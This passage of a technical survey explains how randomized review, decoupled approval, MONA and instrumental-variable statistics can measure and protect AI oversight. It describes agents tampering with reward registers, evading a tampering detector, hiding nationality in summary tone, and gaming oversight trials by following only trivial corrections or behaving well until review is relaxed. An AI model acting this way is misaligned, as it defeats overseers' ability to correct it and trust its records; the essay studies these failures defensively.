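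### The assumption that plays the part of exclusion

Two facts made the corruption cancel. A developer can guarantee that a and k are independent by using a random number generator. That the corruption doesn't depend on the question is an assumption about the world, and it plays the part of the exclusion restriction: the draw of k may affect the recorded rating only through the approval that k deserves. (Decoupled approval is not an instrumental-variable estimate, though. The person always rates the action drawn, so there is no first stage to divide by.)

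Uesato and colleagues call actions *self-aggrandizing* if they specifically raise their own ratings. They accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect decoupling still works if the agent rarely chooses such actions, which fits the threshold of 0.2 in the example, but they leave the proof to future work.

Human raters could easily break the assumption. A compliment that puts a user in a good mood might raise all ratings about equally, but a message that convinces the user that false booking confirmations are harmless raises the ratings of false confirmations in particular. Even the addictive games seem to break the assumption, since a user hooked on games will probably give higher ratings to further games but not to everything else the assistant might do.

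The corruption also has to be additive, but tampering can't add to a rating that is already at its maximum, such as a thumbs-up. If tampering instead fixed every recorded rating at 5, honest work's lead in the example would shrink from 1 to 1 − p. If it reversed the sign of every rating, the lead would be 1 − 2p, and training would favour tampering once p exceeded one half.

When the assistant is a language model, the action a person rates may be text that the person has to read. A persuasive false confirmation can then mislead the overseer even if the assistant never sends it to a customer. Drawing it independently of the message actually sent does not prevent this. Decoupling also does not correct honest mistakes, because if the overseer approves of a false confirmation, that approval is δ itself, and training will optimize for it.

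### How the policy can become a confounder

Even when the assumption holds, independence at each step may not be enough. Uesato and colleagues also built a Q-learning version, which keeps a running average of each action's ratings. They tested it on a problem with two actions: an honest one that earned an approval of 1, and a tampering one that earned 0 but added 10 to the recorded rating. Without further correction, the agent usually came to prefer tampering.

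This happened because the policy changes during training. When the agent favours tampering, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more. The following invented figures, with 100 steps at each stage, show the effect:

| Stage | Chance of tampering, and of asking about it | Average rating of tampering | Average rating of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 9 (90 ratings) | 10 (10 ratings) |
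| Late | 10% | 1 (10 ratings) | 2 (90 ratings) |
| Both stages pooled | | 8.2 | 2.8 |

Honest work is rated 1 point higher than tampering at each stage, but far lower in the pooled averages, because most ratings of tampering come from the stage when the agent was inflating every rating. The policy affects both which action is rated and how corrupted the rating is, just as difficulty affected both which flight bookings were reviewed and which failed.

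The remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, which here means dividing each answer's weight by the agent's chance of asking that question. In the invented example, both stages then count equally for both actions, and honest work leads by 6 to 5. Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs in which the agent favoured honest work more than 80% of the time. The agent did so in 98% of runs with decoupling and the weights, 15% with decoupling alone, and none without decoupling. The figure was 95% for the policy-gradient version, which doesn't need the weights.

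A developer who pools randomly reviewed tasks from several versions of an agent faces the same problem if the review rate changed between versions.

### Apples and movable blocks

The main experiment took place in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind. Feedback reaches the agent only through *registers*, which are objects in that world. A typical register is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis represents the current rating. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next rating, and moving the other corrupts every later rating in the episode.

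In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

The approval came from a neural network rather than from people. The network had already learned the task from secure rewards. It accurately rated how well actions worked for collecting apples, but it was not designed to penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10.

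| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning from secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

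The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often.

Most of the drop from 78% came from myopic learning rather than decoupling. The agents trained on ordinary approval learned myopically, so they had no reason to look for a register. They gathered apples until they came across one, used it to raise their rating, and went back to gathering apples. Decoupling lowered the figure further, from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning.

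Each result is an average over only two training runs with different random seeds, and 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three seeds. The 12-point improvement is therefore probably real. The small gain in true reward, from 13.4 to 13.7, is well within the variation between seeds.

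Decoupling made no difference to the policy-gradient agents on a second task, where they had to collect some objects and avoid others. Standard training led to tampering in 68% of episodes, and both ordinary and decoupled approval reduced this to 1%. The approving network had learned to disapprove of tampering, which may have been enough to prevent it. Decoupling had a much clearer benefit on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, where the decoupled agent earned more than 80% of the approver's true reward on every problem and the ordinary approval agent did so on only 35%. But the researchers had generated the corruption in those problems to satisfy their assumption.

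Uesato and colleagues doubt that REALab satisfies this condition exactly, so the low tampering rate there is some evidence that the method tolerates violations. The experiment provides less evidence about whether people could supply the ratings. Training took about 100 million steps, and a person would have to judge actions the agent never took by imagining what would have followed. The method also depends on approval being accurate before any corruption.

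### A detector that the agent learned to evade

A more obvious defence is to detect tampering and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of agents that did and did not tamper. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent kept out of its training data. Adding the detector to the agent with secure rewards cut that agent's accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

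They then trained a new standard agent with the detector in place. The agent lost reward in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability passed one half. The earlier agent had simply moved one block to the desired place, but the new one eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. So the detector's perfect record on an existing agent was a poor guide to its performance against an agent trained to get past it.

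The problem persists in language models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties from programmed monitors prevented the reward hacks that the monitors detected, but models still learned the hacks that the monitors missed. The paper proposes using a monitor to control how the model learns without changing its reward, so that training does not teach the model to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

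Decoupling has a similar advantage over a penalty, since it gives the agent no detector to evade. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining the two, using detection to discourage tampering and decoupling to ensure that undetected tampering earns no extra reward.

### From decoupling to MONA

Decoupled approval was developed when the agents being trained were small networks collecting virtual apples. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced it as closely related to counterfactual oracles, which also separate the output that people act on from the output used in training. Later work on language models kept the idea of approving individual actions, but generally did not sample a separate action to rate.

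An intermediate stage was *process-based feedback*, where people judge each step of the work instead of its final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls decoupling a "particularly pure version" of it. An assistant trained this way could still change its user's preferences, but the changes would come too late to affect the rating of the action that caused them. Training would therefore not reinforce that action for causing them.

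Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this into MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method for language-model agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. An agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

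In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them and did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With the same ratings, MONA produced a model that got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. MONA did not apply the reward for passing the tests to the step where the model wrote them, so the model no longer benefited from making them easy.

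In a second experiment, on loan decisions, the model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

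A monitor penalized the model for any mention of nationality, but the penalty may not be why the model hid this information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

Like decoupled approval, MONA is myopic and uses approval, but its overseer rates the action the agent actually takes instead of one drawn independently. Its closest counterpart in REALab is therefore the ordinary approval agent, which did not plan ahead to tamper but threw any register it came across. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent likewise has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for example by misleading the rater. They call such cases *single-step* reward hacking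 and leave them to other methods.

Adding a second draw to MONA would protect against actions that inflate every rating, but the action under review could still fool the rater.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a variant they describe as "conceptually related to decoupled approval". After each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The model in training could no longer coordinate with itself across steps, but it learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the reward hacking returned. The variant rated the summary the model had actually written, by what that summary went on to cause, so its failure is not a failure of decoupled approval as Uesato and colleagues defined it. It shows that handing the later steps to a separate model is no substitute for making the rating independent of the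 action's effects.

MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues list MONA among methods for dealing with deception that agents carry out over several steps.

Finding a good source of approval remains a practical obstacle. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited the third of the original experiments, where an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera. In the original data, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA never did and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. That version of MONA used perfect approval, which Heath replaced with approval learned from examples. The best resulting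 agent never used the trick but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Most of Heath's results come from single runs, and the runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack its reward, and that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking.

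## Compliance and the ways an agent can choose it

In decoupled approval, the person always rates the randomly drawn action. In most other oversight, overseers do not always follow the draw. The agent may also have a choice after a review produces a correction, because it may carry out the correction, ignore it, or finish the task before the correction arrives.

Only the overseer's compliance matters if the company wants to estimate the effect of review, but the agent's matters too if the company wants the effect of corrections that the agent follows. The same mathematics covers both cases. However, an overseer who runs out of time has no stake in the estimate, whereas an agent may gain from it.

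### Four types of task

For each task, let D(1) be 1 if the task would get a review when the draw selects it, and 0 otherwise. D(0) is the same indicator for when the draw does not select the task. The pair of values is the task's type.

| Type | D(0) | D(1) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 0 | 1 | An ordinary booking, which overseers check if the draw tells them to |
| Always-taker | 1 | 1 | An alarming booking, which overseers check in any case |
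| Never-taker | 0 | 0 | A booking that comes in when no overseer is free |
| Defier | 1 | 0 | A booking that an overseer would have checked unprompted, but leaves to a colleague once it is on the official list |

Nobody can tell a single task's type from the records, because they show only what happened under one result of the coin flip. An assigned task that was reviewed could be a complier or an always-taker. The share of each type is easier to work out. In the first worked example, overseers reviewed 80% of assigned tasks and 10% of the others. If there are no defiers, 10% of tasks are always-takers, 20% are never-takers and 70% are compliers.

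Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026) note in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* that the average characteristics of each type can also be calculated. Suppose that 100 of the 500 tasks in each half are difficult. Of the 50 unassigned tasks that overseers reviewed anyway, 30 are difficult, so about 60% of always-takers are difficult tasks. The 400 reviewed tasks in the assigned half include 72 difficult ones. About 30 of these are always-takers, which leaves 42 among the 350 compliers, or 12%. The company's estimate of the effect of review would then come mostly from easy bookings.

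### The local average treatment effect

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved what the Wald ratio measures when the treatment helps some cases more than others. Besides independence, exclusion and relevance, they assume *monotonicity*, which means that the draw moves review status in one direction only: D(1) ≥ D(0) for every task. Then

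Wald ratio = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) > D(0)].

The right-hand side is the average effect of review among compliers, which they named the *local average treatment effect*, or LATE.

The proof is short. A task's outcome is Y(0) + D × (Y(1) − Y(0)), so switching the draw from 0 to 1 changes it by

(D(1) − D(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)).

The first factor is 1 for compliers, −1 for defiers and 0 for everything else. Without monotonicity, the ratio is therefore

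(share of compliers × their effect − share of defiers × their effect) / (share of compliers − share of defiers).

With no defiers, the second term in each bracket disappears and the compliers' effect remains.

Defiers can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose the treatment is double-checking a booking, and the draw decides whether the company warns the agent about grading. On 40% of bookings, the warning makes the agent double-check, which raises success by 10 points. Another 20% are difficult bookings that the agent double-checks only if it isn't warned. If warned, it spends the time on a persuasive summary instead, though double-checking would have raised success by 30 points. The warning doesn't change whether the agent double-checks the other 40%. The difference in success between the warned and unwarned halves is 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 points, the first stage is 0.4 − 0.2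 = 0.2, and the ratio is −10. The company would conclude that double-checking lowers success by 10 points, although it never lowers success on any booking.

The ratio would still be right if compliers and defiers had the same average effect, as *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (2021) points out. That seems unlikely here, since the agent double-checked the difficult bookings unprompted because they needed it.

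Imbens and Angrist give an example where monotonicity probably fails even though everyone acts in good faith. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and each applicant is randomly assigned to one of them. One official accepts more people than the other. Monotonicity requires the lenient official to accept everyone the strict one would accept, which is implausible if they weigh several criteria differently. A company that sends each proposed action at random to one of two reviewers, or to either a person or a monitoring program, has the same problem. The stricter reviewer may stop more actions overall but still pass some that the other would have stopped.

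Monotonicity concerns both D(0) and D(1) for the same task, and only one of them is ever observed, so no data can confirm it. But a company can guarantee it by preventing overseers from opening unassigned tasks. D(0) is then always 0, so there are no defiers or always-takers. The drawback is that an overseer who notices something alarming in an unassigned booking has to leave it alone.

### Is a local effect worth knowing?

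Some economists think the LATE is not the effect that anyone wants to know. Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, imagines the World Bank studying whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. Its instrument is the government's designation of some cities as special infrastructure areas. The LATE is then the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. This generally differs from the average over the designated cities or over all cities, and Deaton sees no reason why the Bank should want it.

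An earthquake that destroyed some stations could also serve as an instrument, but it would measure the effect in different cities and might give a different answer. So the choice of instrument determines what the researchers measure, often before they have thought about what they want to know. Deaton writes, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." He thinks researchers should study the mechanism behind the differences in effect between cities.

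Imbens (2009) replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing*. He agrees that the LATE is often not the average researchers set out to estimate, but he prefers a credible estimate for part of a population to one with little credibility for all of it. His example is a decision in California about reducing class sizes, where the available evidence came from an experiment in Tennessee, Israeli data and natural variation in the size of year groups in Connecticut. None of it answers the California question, but Imbens argues that a sensible official would learn something from each study, and more from all three.

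On the overseers' compliance, Imbens's argument seems stronger than Deaton's. The compliers are the bookings that get checked when the company tells its staff to check them, and a manager deciding on staffing wants to know about roughly this group. The company can also repeat the trial with other teams, much as the class-size studies covered different schools. Deaton's objection is stronger when the agent itself determines which tasks are compliers.

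### When the agent picks the compliers

In his 2014 survey, Imbens goes back to a model by the economist A. D. Roy in which people choose between hunting and fishing. Each person knows how much they would catch either way and picks the better occupation. If two people choose differently, that is evidence that they differ in what they would catch. An instrument that changes the cost of a choice reveals the effect only on people who choose differently because of that change.

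An agent that can decide whether to follow corrections is in a similar position. Suppose a reviewer has found a fault in every booking in a sample, and a coin flip decides whether the agent receives the reviewer's correction. The agent follows the correction in 60% of cases, which raises success in those cases by 10 points, and closes the conversation first in the other 40%. Success therefore differs by 6 points between the two coin-flip groups, and dividing this by the first stage of 0.6 gives 10 points. This is the correct local effect because monotonicity and exclusion both hold.

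The effect of making the agent follow every correction depends on why it avoids some of them. Suppose that 30% of the bookings on which it avoids correction succeed anyway. If the agent is hiding false confirmations, following the corrections might raise success on these bookings from 30% to 90%. The average effect over all faulty bookings would then be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 points. If the agent is sensibly refusing bad advice, following it might lower success from 30% to 10%, and the average effect would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points. The trial data are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the agent is evasive or has good judgement.

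Training makes this worse because it can change which corrections the agent follows. The local effect can therefore rise or fall from one version of the agent to the next even if every correction is as useful as before. If the company uses the estimate to decide how much oversight to keep, an agent that does better with less oversight would gain by following only trivial corrections. Its overseers would see an estimate near zero, which would be accurate for the corrections the agent followed.

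### Strategy within a trial

*Strategyproof Decision-Making in Panel Data Settings and Beyond* (Harris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) studies subjects who change their behaviour to get the treatment they want. In its main example, an online shop offers bigger discounts to customers who have used the site less, so customers who know this can stay away to get a bigger discount. It also cites a real case in which managers of Zara clothing stores misreported their stock to increase sales at their own branch.

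In their model, the shop first learns from customers whose discounts it assigned at random. They write that these customers have no incentive to strategize beforehand. The shop then applies a rule based on the results to new customers, who do strategize.

The claim about the first group is correct under the model's assumptions. A customer with a one-in-three chance of each discount has the same chance after a month away from the site, so staying away achieves nothing. Besides a fair draw, the argument requires that the customer gain nothing from the rule the shop later derives, or have too little influence on it to bother trying to change it. In the model, the new customers are different people, and each customer in the trial supplies only a small part of the data.

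An AI agent may produce all the data behind a rule that then applies to it. Suppose a company runs a trial of 10,000 bookings and chooses half at random for review. If the unreviewed half does as well as the reviewed half, the company will not review the next million. An agent that gains one point each time it cuts a corner on an unreviewed booking could earn 5,000 points during the trial. If it works honestly instead, it gives up those points but can earn a million afterwards. The draw is fair, the agent cannot predict it, and the estimate that review adds nothing is correct for the agent's behaviour in the trial, but the company wrongly assumes that this behaviour will continue.

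Such a plan requires an agent that cares about what happens after the current task. As Christiano and Dai argued about episodic training, updates based on one episode at a time should not reward that sort of sacrifice. But developers can produce the same result without any planning by the agent if they run trials on many versions and keep the ones that look good, because this selects for good behaviour in trials.

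The obvious defence is never to announce the end of the trial, and to keep reviewing a random share of the work for as long as the agent is in use. Another is to design the later rule to allow for strategic behaviour. Harris, Agarwal and colleagues prove that if there are only two treatments, some rule always gives every subject the right one despite limited manipulation. Suppose the company wants to grant lighter review to agents with clean records on at least 95% of tasks. If an agent can inflate its clean-record rate by up to two percentage points, the company should require 97%. Every agent that deserves lighter review can reach that figure, while an agent at 94% can reach only 96%.

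With three or more treatments, such a rule does not exist in general. Even with two, deserving agents have to polish their records to qualify, and the company has to know how much polishing is possible. In the researchers' experiments with sales data, their method did better than one that ignored strategy, even when the assumed limit on polishing was wrong. Still, few people would want to assume a limit of two points for a capable model with access to its own logs.

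### Reporting the effect of assignment

A company can avoid the question of types by reporting the intention-to-treat effect, which requires neither monotonicity nor exclusion. In the example with defiers, this effect is −2 points, and it is the correct figure for deciding whether to send the warnings.

However, the intention-to-treat effect is a poor guide to the effect of the treatment itself, and may even have the opposite sign. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1994) gives an invented example. The maker of a stomach remedy, PeptAid, posts free samples to a random 10% of households. Ulcers follow in 81% of people who got a sample and 36% of the others, so the intention-to-treat effect is an increase of 45 percentage points. Yet under the paper's assumptions, taking PeptAid must reduce the risk of an ulcer by between 15 and 23 points on average.

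The figures are compatible because the samples reduced use of PeptAid. Only 31% of those who got one took PeptAid, compared with 64% of the others. The Wald ratio is 0.45 / −0.33, or about −1.36, which is impossible for an average effect on a probability. If exclusion holds, the samples must have led some people to take PeptAid and others not to.

The intention-to-treat effect also depends on how often overseers and agents complied during the trial. If the agent later starts to ignore corrections, the trial's estimate no longer applies.

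### Bounds instead of a single number

Balke and Pearl calculate their range for PeptAid with a general method. They divide subjects into 16 groups by how each would respond to the draw and to the treatment. The data limit the possible sizes of these groups. *Linear programming*, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum under such limits, then gives the highest and lowest average effects that fit the data. The method requires independence and exclusion, but not monotonicity.

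If there are no defiers, anyone can do the calculation by hand. The bookings from the first worked example need a little more detail:

| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to review | 300 of 400 succeed | 50 of 100 succeed |
| Not assigned | 20 of 50 succeed | 295 of 450 succeed |

Always-takers succeed 40% of the time with review (20 of 50), and never-takers 50% of the time without it (50 of 100). Subtracting these groups from the other two cells shows that compliers succeed 80% of the time with review (280 of 350) and 70% without it (245 of 350). The average effect over all tasks is therefore

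0.7 × (0.8 − 0.7) + 0.1 × (0.4 − a) + 0.2 × (n − 0.5),

where a is the success rate that always-takers would have without review, and n is the rate that never-takers would have with it. Nobody has observed either, because always-takers always get a review and never-takers never do. In the worst case a = 1 and n = 0, and the average effect is −9 points. In the best case a = 0 and n = 1, and it is +21 points. The local effect of 10 points lies comfortably inside this range, but the data cannot rule out that reviewing everything would do harm.

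The range is 30 points wide, which equals the share of tasks that are not compliers. It can still be useful if the effect is large. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) reports an example from Pearl with 337 patients in a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Although 38.8% of those assigned the drug did not take it, the bounds on its average effect were 39.2 and 78.0 points. Both are well above zero, though they ignore chance variation between samples.

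More often the range is too wide to support a conclusion. Locher and colleagues apply the method to a trial that offered extra MRI scans to women with very dense breast tissue, 41% of whom declined. Among women who accepted, the scans lowered the rate of breast cancer by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. For all the women, the bounds run from a reduction of 0.45 points to an increase of 40.2 points. The upper bound is the case in which every woman who declined would have developed cancer if scanned.

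No doctor would believe that. Locher and colleagues find that the average effect would be zero only if the scans more than doubled the cancer rate among the women who declined. Anyone who rules this out can conclude that the scans help on average. If the scans raise the rate among these women by no more than a fifth, the range shrinks to a reduction of 0.21 to 0.45 points.

In the bookings example, if review has no effect on always-takers, it would have to lower the success of never-takers by 35 points to cancel the benefit to compliers. That is hard to believe if overseers skipped those bookings because they were busy, but much easier to believe if the agent chose which bookings to keep from them. Assumptions that narrow the range usually imply that the missing cases are similar to the observed ones, and an agent with something to hide will try to make them different. The company should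 probably keep the wide range for such an agent.

### Enforcing the assignment

The company can also remove the agent's choice. Its software could hold every selected booking until an overseer has reviewed it, apply the correction automatically, and block reviews of all other bookings. Every task is then a complier, as in Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, and the intention-to-treat effect equals the average effect of review.

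Imbens's reply to Deaton supports this approach. He writes that researchers who control the assignment have little to gain and much to lose by letting people choose their own treatment. But if enforcement means that overseers must review 500 bookings in a day, they may approve them without reading them, which would make the reviews worthless even though the records show perfect compliance. Overseers also need an exception for alarming bookings. Before each draw, they could mark the bookings they would insist on reviewing, review all of these, and run the experiment on the rest. The estimate would then cover only the unmarked bookings.

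Enforcement is also weaker against the agent than against the overseers. Software can make the agent issue the corrected ticket, but the agent may be able to cancel it later or do the rest of the task badly. Enforcement would then have hidden a refusal that the company could otherwise have counted.

### Selective trials

In *Selective Trials* (2012), Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg argue instead that experimenters can learn useful information from subjects' choices without giving up randomization. In a *selective trial*, subjects can improve their chance of getting the treatment by giving something up, such as money, but a random draw still decides who gets it.

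An agent might ask for a high chance of review on bookings that it finds hard. A request costs it a little reward and raises the chance from 20% to 80%. Here are some invented results:

| | Success with review | Success without review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asked for review (30% of bookings) | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Agent did not ask (70% of bookings) | 85% | 83% | 2 points |

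Each row is its own randomized trial. An ordinary trial would have found only the average effect of about 9 points. The selective trial shows that reviews are valuable where the agent asks for them and have almost no effect elsewhere.

Chassang and colleagues were especially interested in effort. A new seed, for example, may fail in a trial because farmers who doubted it did not look after it properly. A *blind* trial, in which subjects know their chance of treatment but not whether they got it, can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the subjects' effort. To run such a trial on the agent, the company could randomly assign a booking a 20% or an 80% chance of correction, tell the agent which, and apply that chance. Overseers would make any correction after the agent has finished but before the airline receives the booking.

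| | 20% chance of correction | 80% chance of correction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% succeed | 76% succeed |
| Correction | 78% succeed | 88% succeed |

The agent doesn't know the result of the draw while it works, so the 6-point difference in the first row comes from its response to the higher chance. Correction adds 8 points to its usual work and 12 points to its more careful work. (Over many rounds of training the agent would also adapt to these rates.)

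All this takes more data than an ordinary trial because the company has to divide the same bookings among more groups. Each request also has to carry a penalty that matters to the agent. If the penalty is a deduction from reward, training will teach the agent to make the requests that increase its total reward, which may not be the ones where review helps most. If the agent makes the same request every time, the company still has an ordinary randomized trial. An agent that wants the company to believe reviews are useless is a bigger problem, because it can accept the penalty and request reviews of bookings it has already got right.

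## Weak instruments and rare checks

A draw can meet every condition for an instrument and still produce an estimate too imprecise to use. This happens when the draw selects few actions, or when selection barely changes the treatment. Oversight of a busy AI system tends to have both problems, since reviews are expensive and neither overseers nor agents follow the draw completely.

### How precise the Wald ratio is

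Suppose each of n actions has a chance p of selection, and selection raises the average treatment by π, the first stage. Let σ be the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the treatment does not explain. The standard formula, which Angrist and Kolesár (2021) give in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, then puts the standard error of the Wald ratio at approximately

σ / (π × √(n × p × (1 − p))).

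Suppose the flight-booking company wants to know how much double-checking helps. It picks a random 1% of 10,000 bookings and notifies the assistant that each of these will be reviewed. The treatment is the share of a booking's details that the assistant double-checks. This share has a variance of 0.09, and a notice raises its average from 0.4 to 0.5, so the first stage is 0.1. About half of all bookings succeed, so the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5. Assume notices affect success only through double-checking.

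The standard error is 0.5 / (0.1 × √99), or about 0.5. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends almost 100 percentage points to either side of the estimate. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the company has learned almost nothing about the treatment's effect.

The draw selects about 100 bookings, and the success rate of 100 bookings varies by about 5 points by chance. The company could tolerate that much noise if it only wanted to know the success rate, but the Wald ratio divides by 0.1, which increases the noise to about 50 points.

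| Change to the trial | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | ±98 points |
| Notify half of the bookings | 0.10 | ±20 points |
| Run the trial on 1,000,000 bookings | 0.05 | ±10 points |
| Raise the first stage from 0.1 to 1 | 0.05 | ±10 points |

Only the last change requires no extra reviews. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, economist David McKenzie explains that the sample an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the first stage. If only 10% of the people offered a programme take part, the experiment needs 100 times as many people as it would with full participation. McKenzie's own trial of financial education had a take-up of 0.8%, which by the same rule multiplies the required sample by more than 15,000.

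### Bias when the first stage is mostly noise

The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the *F statistic*, which is the squared ratio of the estimated first stage to its standard error. Here the standard error is 0.3 / √99, or about 0.03, so F is about 11.

When F is very small, the estimate is biased as well as noisy. If the draw has no effect on which bookings get a review, one group will still contain a few more of the difficult bookings by chance. That group will have more reviews and more failures, because difficulty affects both. The estimate is the ratio of these two chance differences, so it reflects the confounder rather than the effect of review. Angrist and Kolesár show that with a useless instrument, the median estimate equals the ordinary confounded comparison. In the company's original data, that comparison made review appear to lower success by 20 points when it actually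 raised it by 10, and a random draw that overseers ignored would typically give the same wrong answer.

With a single instrument, this bias fades quickly. By Angrist and Kolesár's formula, it is at most 41% of the ordinary comparison's bias when the expected F is 2, about 5% when it is 5, and a tenth of a percent in the double-checking example. (These figures refer to the median because the ratio has no mean. Its denominator can fall so close to zero that the average never settles down.)

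The bias is much more dangerous with many weak instruments. Angrist and Krueger (1991) estimated the effect of schooling on earnings, using the quarter of the year in which a man was born as the instrument because it affects how long the law keeps him in school. Some versions combined quarter of birth with other characteristics to create 180 instruments. Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with instrumental variables estimation*, warned that such estimates are biased in the same direction as ordinary regression. They replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones, which could not affect schooling, and got much the same estimates and standard errors, even with a sample of over 329,000 men.

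Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, reanalysed the same data. The first-stage F-statistic was 30.5 with three instruments but 1.9 with 178. A company that splits one draw into separate instruments for every tool, week and type of customer could make the same mistake, and could not detect it from its standard errors.

### How large F should be

Staiger and Stock showed that the usual intervals can fail when F is small, however large the sample. In their review *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018) trace the rule of thumb that F should exceed 10 to that paper. Some error is still possible under this rule. With one instrument, a cutoff of about 9 guards only against wrongly rejecting the truth more than 15% of the time in a test meant to do so 5% of the time.

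Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* that a true 5% test requires an F above 104.7. Researchers who keep the threshold of 10 must extend their intervals by 3.43 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Lee and colleagues applied these corrections to results in the *American Economic Review* that had an F above 10 and looked statistically significant, and at least half lost their significance. Their published version (2022) replaces the single threshold with the *tF* procedure, which widens the standard error gradually as F falls.

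Angrist and Kolesár reply that these corrections guard against a case that rarely arises. The harm a weak instrument does depends on the correlation, ρ, between the unexplained parts of the treatment and the outcome, and Lee and colleagues assume the worst possible value, 1 or −1. If ρ is between −0.76 and 0.76, a 5% test with a single instrument rejects a true hypothesis less than 10% of the time, however weak the instrument is, because the standard error grows along with the bias. In three well-known studies they examined, ρ never exceeded 0.47 in absolute value. They argue that ρ is usually modest because causal effects and the biases of ordinary regression are usually modest.

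Angrist and Kolesár approximate ρ by multiplying the bias of the ordinary comparison by the standard deviation of the treatment and dividing by that of the outcome. For the overseers who chose difficult bookings, this gives about −0.27, well inside the safe range. But an agent may know far more about its own work than a student knows about future earnings. If it double-checks exactly the bookings it can already tell will succeed, and the checks achieve nothing, ρ is close to 1. Angrist and Kolesár's reassurance seems sound when people decide who gets the treatment, but I would not extend it to a capable agent that decides for itself.

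A large F also doesn't mean an estimate is precise. In the double-checking example, the standard error equals (0.5 / 0.3) / √F. The company could reach an F of 104.7 with about 95,000 bookings, but its confidence interval would still be ±32 points.

It would be a mistake to run many trials and keep only those in which F passes the threshold. Andrews and colleagues simulated this using published studies. Without screening, tests meant to wrongly reject the truth 5% of the time did so up to 35% of the time. When they kept only results with F above 10, the worst rate exceeded 70%. A weak instrument passes the threshold mainly when chance has exaggerated its first stage, and the same chance imbalance distorts the estimate.

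Rare draws also complicate the calculation of F. The simplest formula assumes equal noise in both groups, so it estimates the noise almost entirely from the 99% of bookings that were not drawn, even though almost all the uncertainty comes from the 1% that were. Andrews and colleagues recommend a version that allows the noise to differ between the groups.

### The Anderson–Rubin test

There is a way to avoid dividing by the first stage. Suppose that double-checking every detail of a booking, instead of none, really raises its chance of success by b. If we subtract b × D from each booking's outcome Y, where D is the share of details double-checked, the draw should have no remaining effect. The *Anderson–Rubin test*, which dates from 1949, checks whether it does. It calculates

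(gap in Y − b × gap in D) / standard error of this difference,

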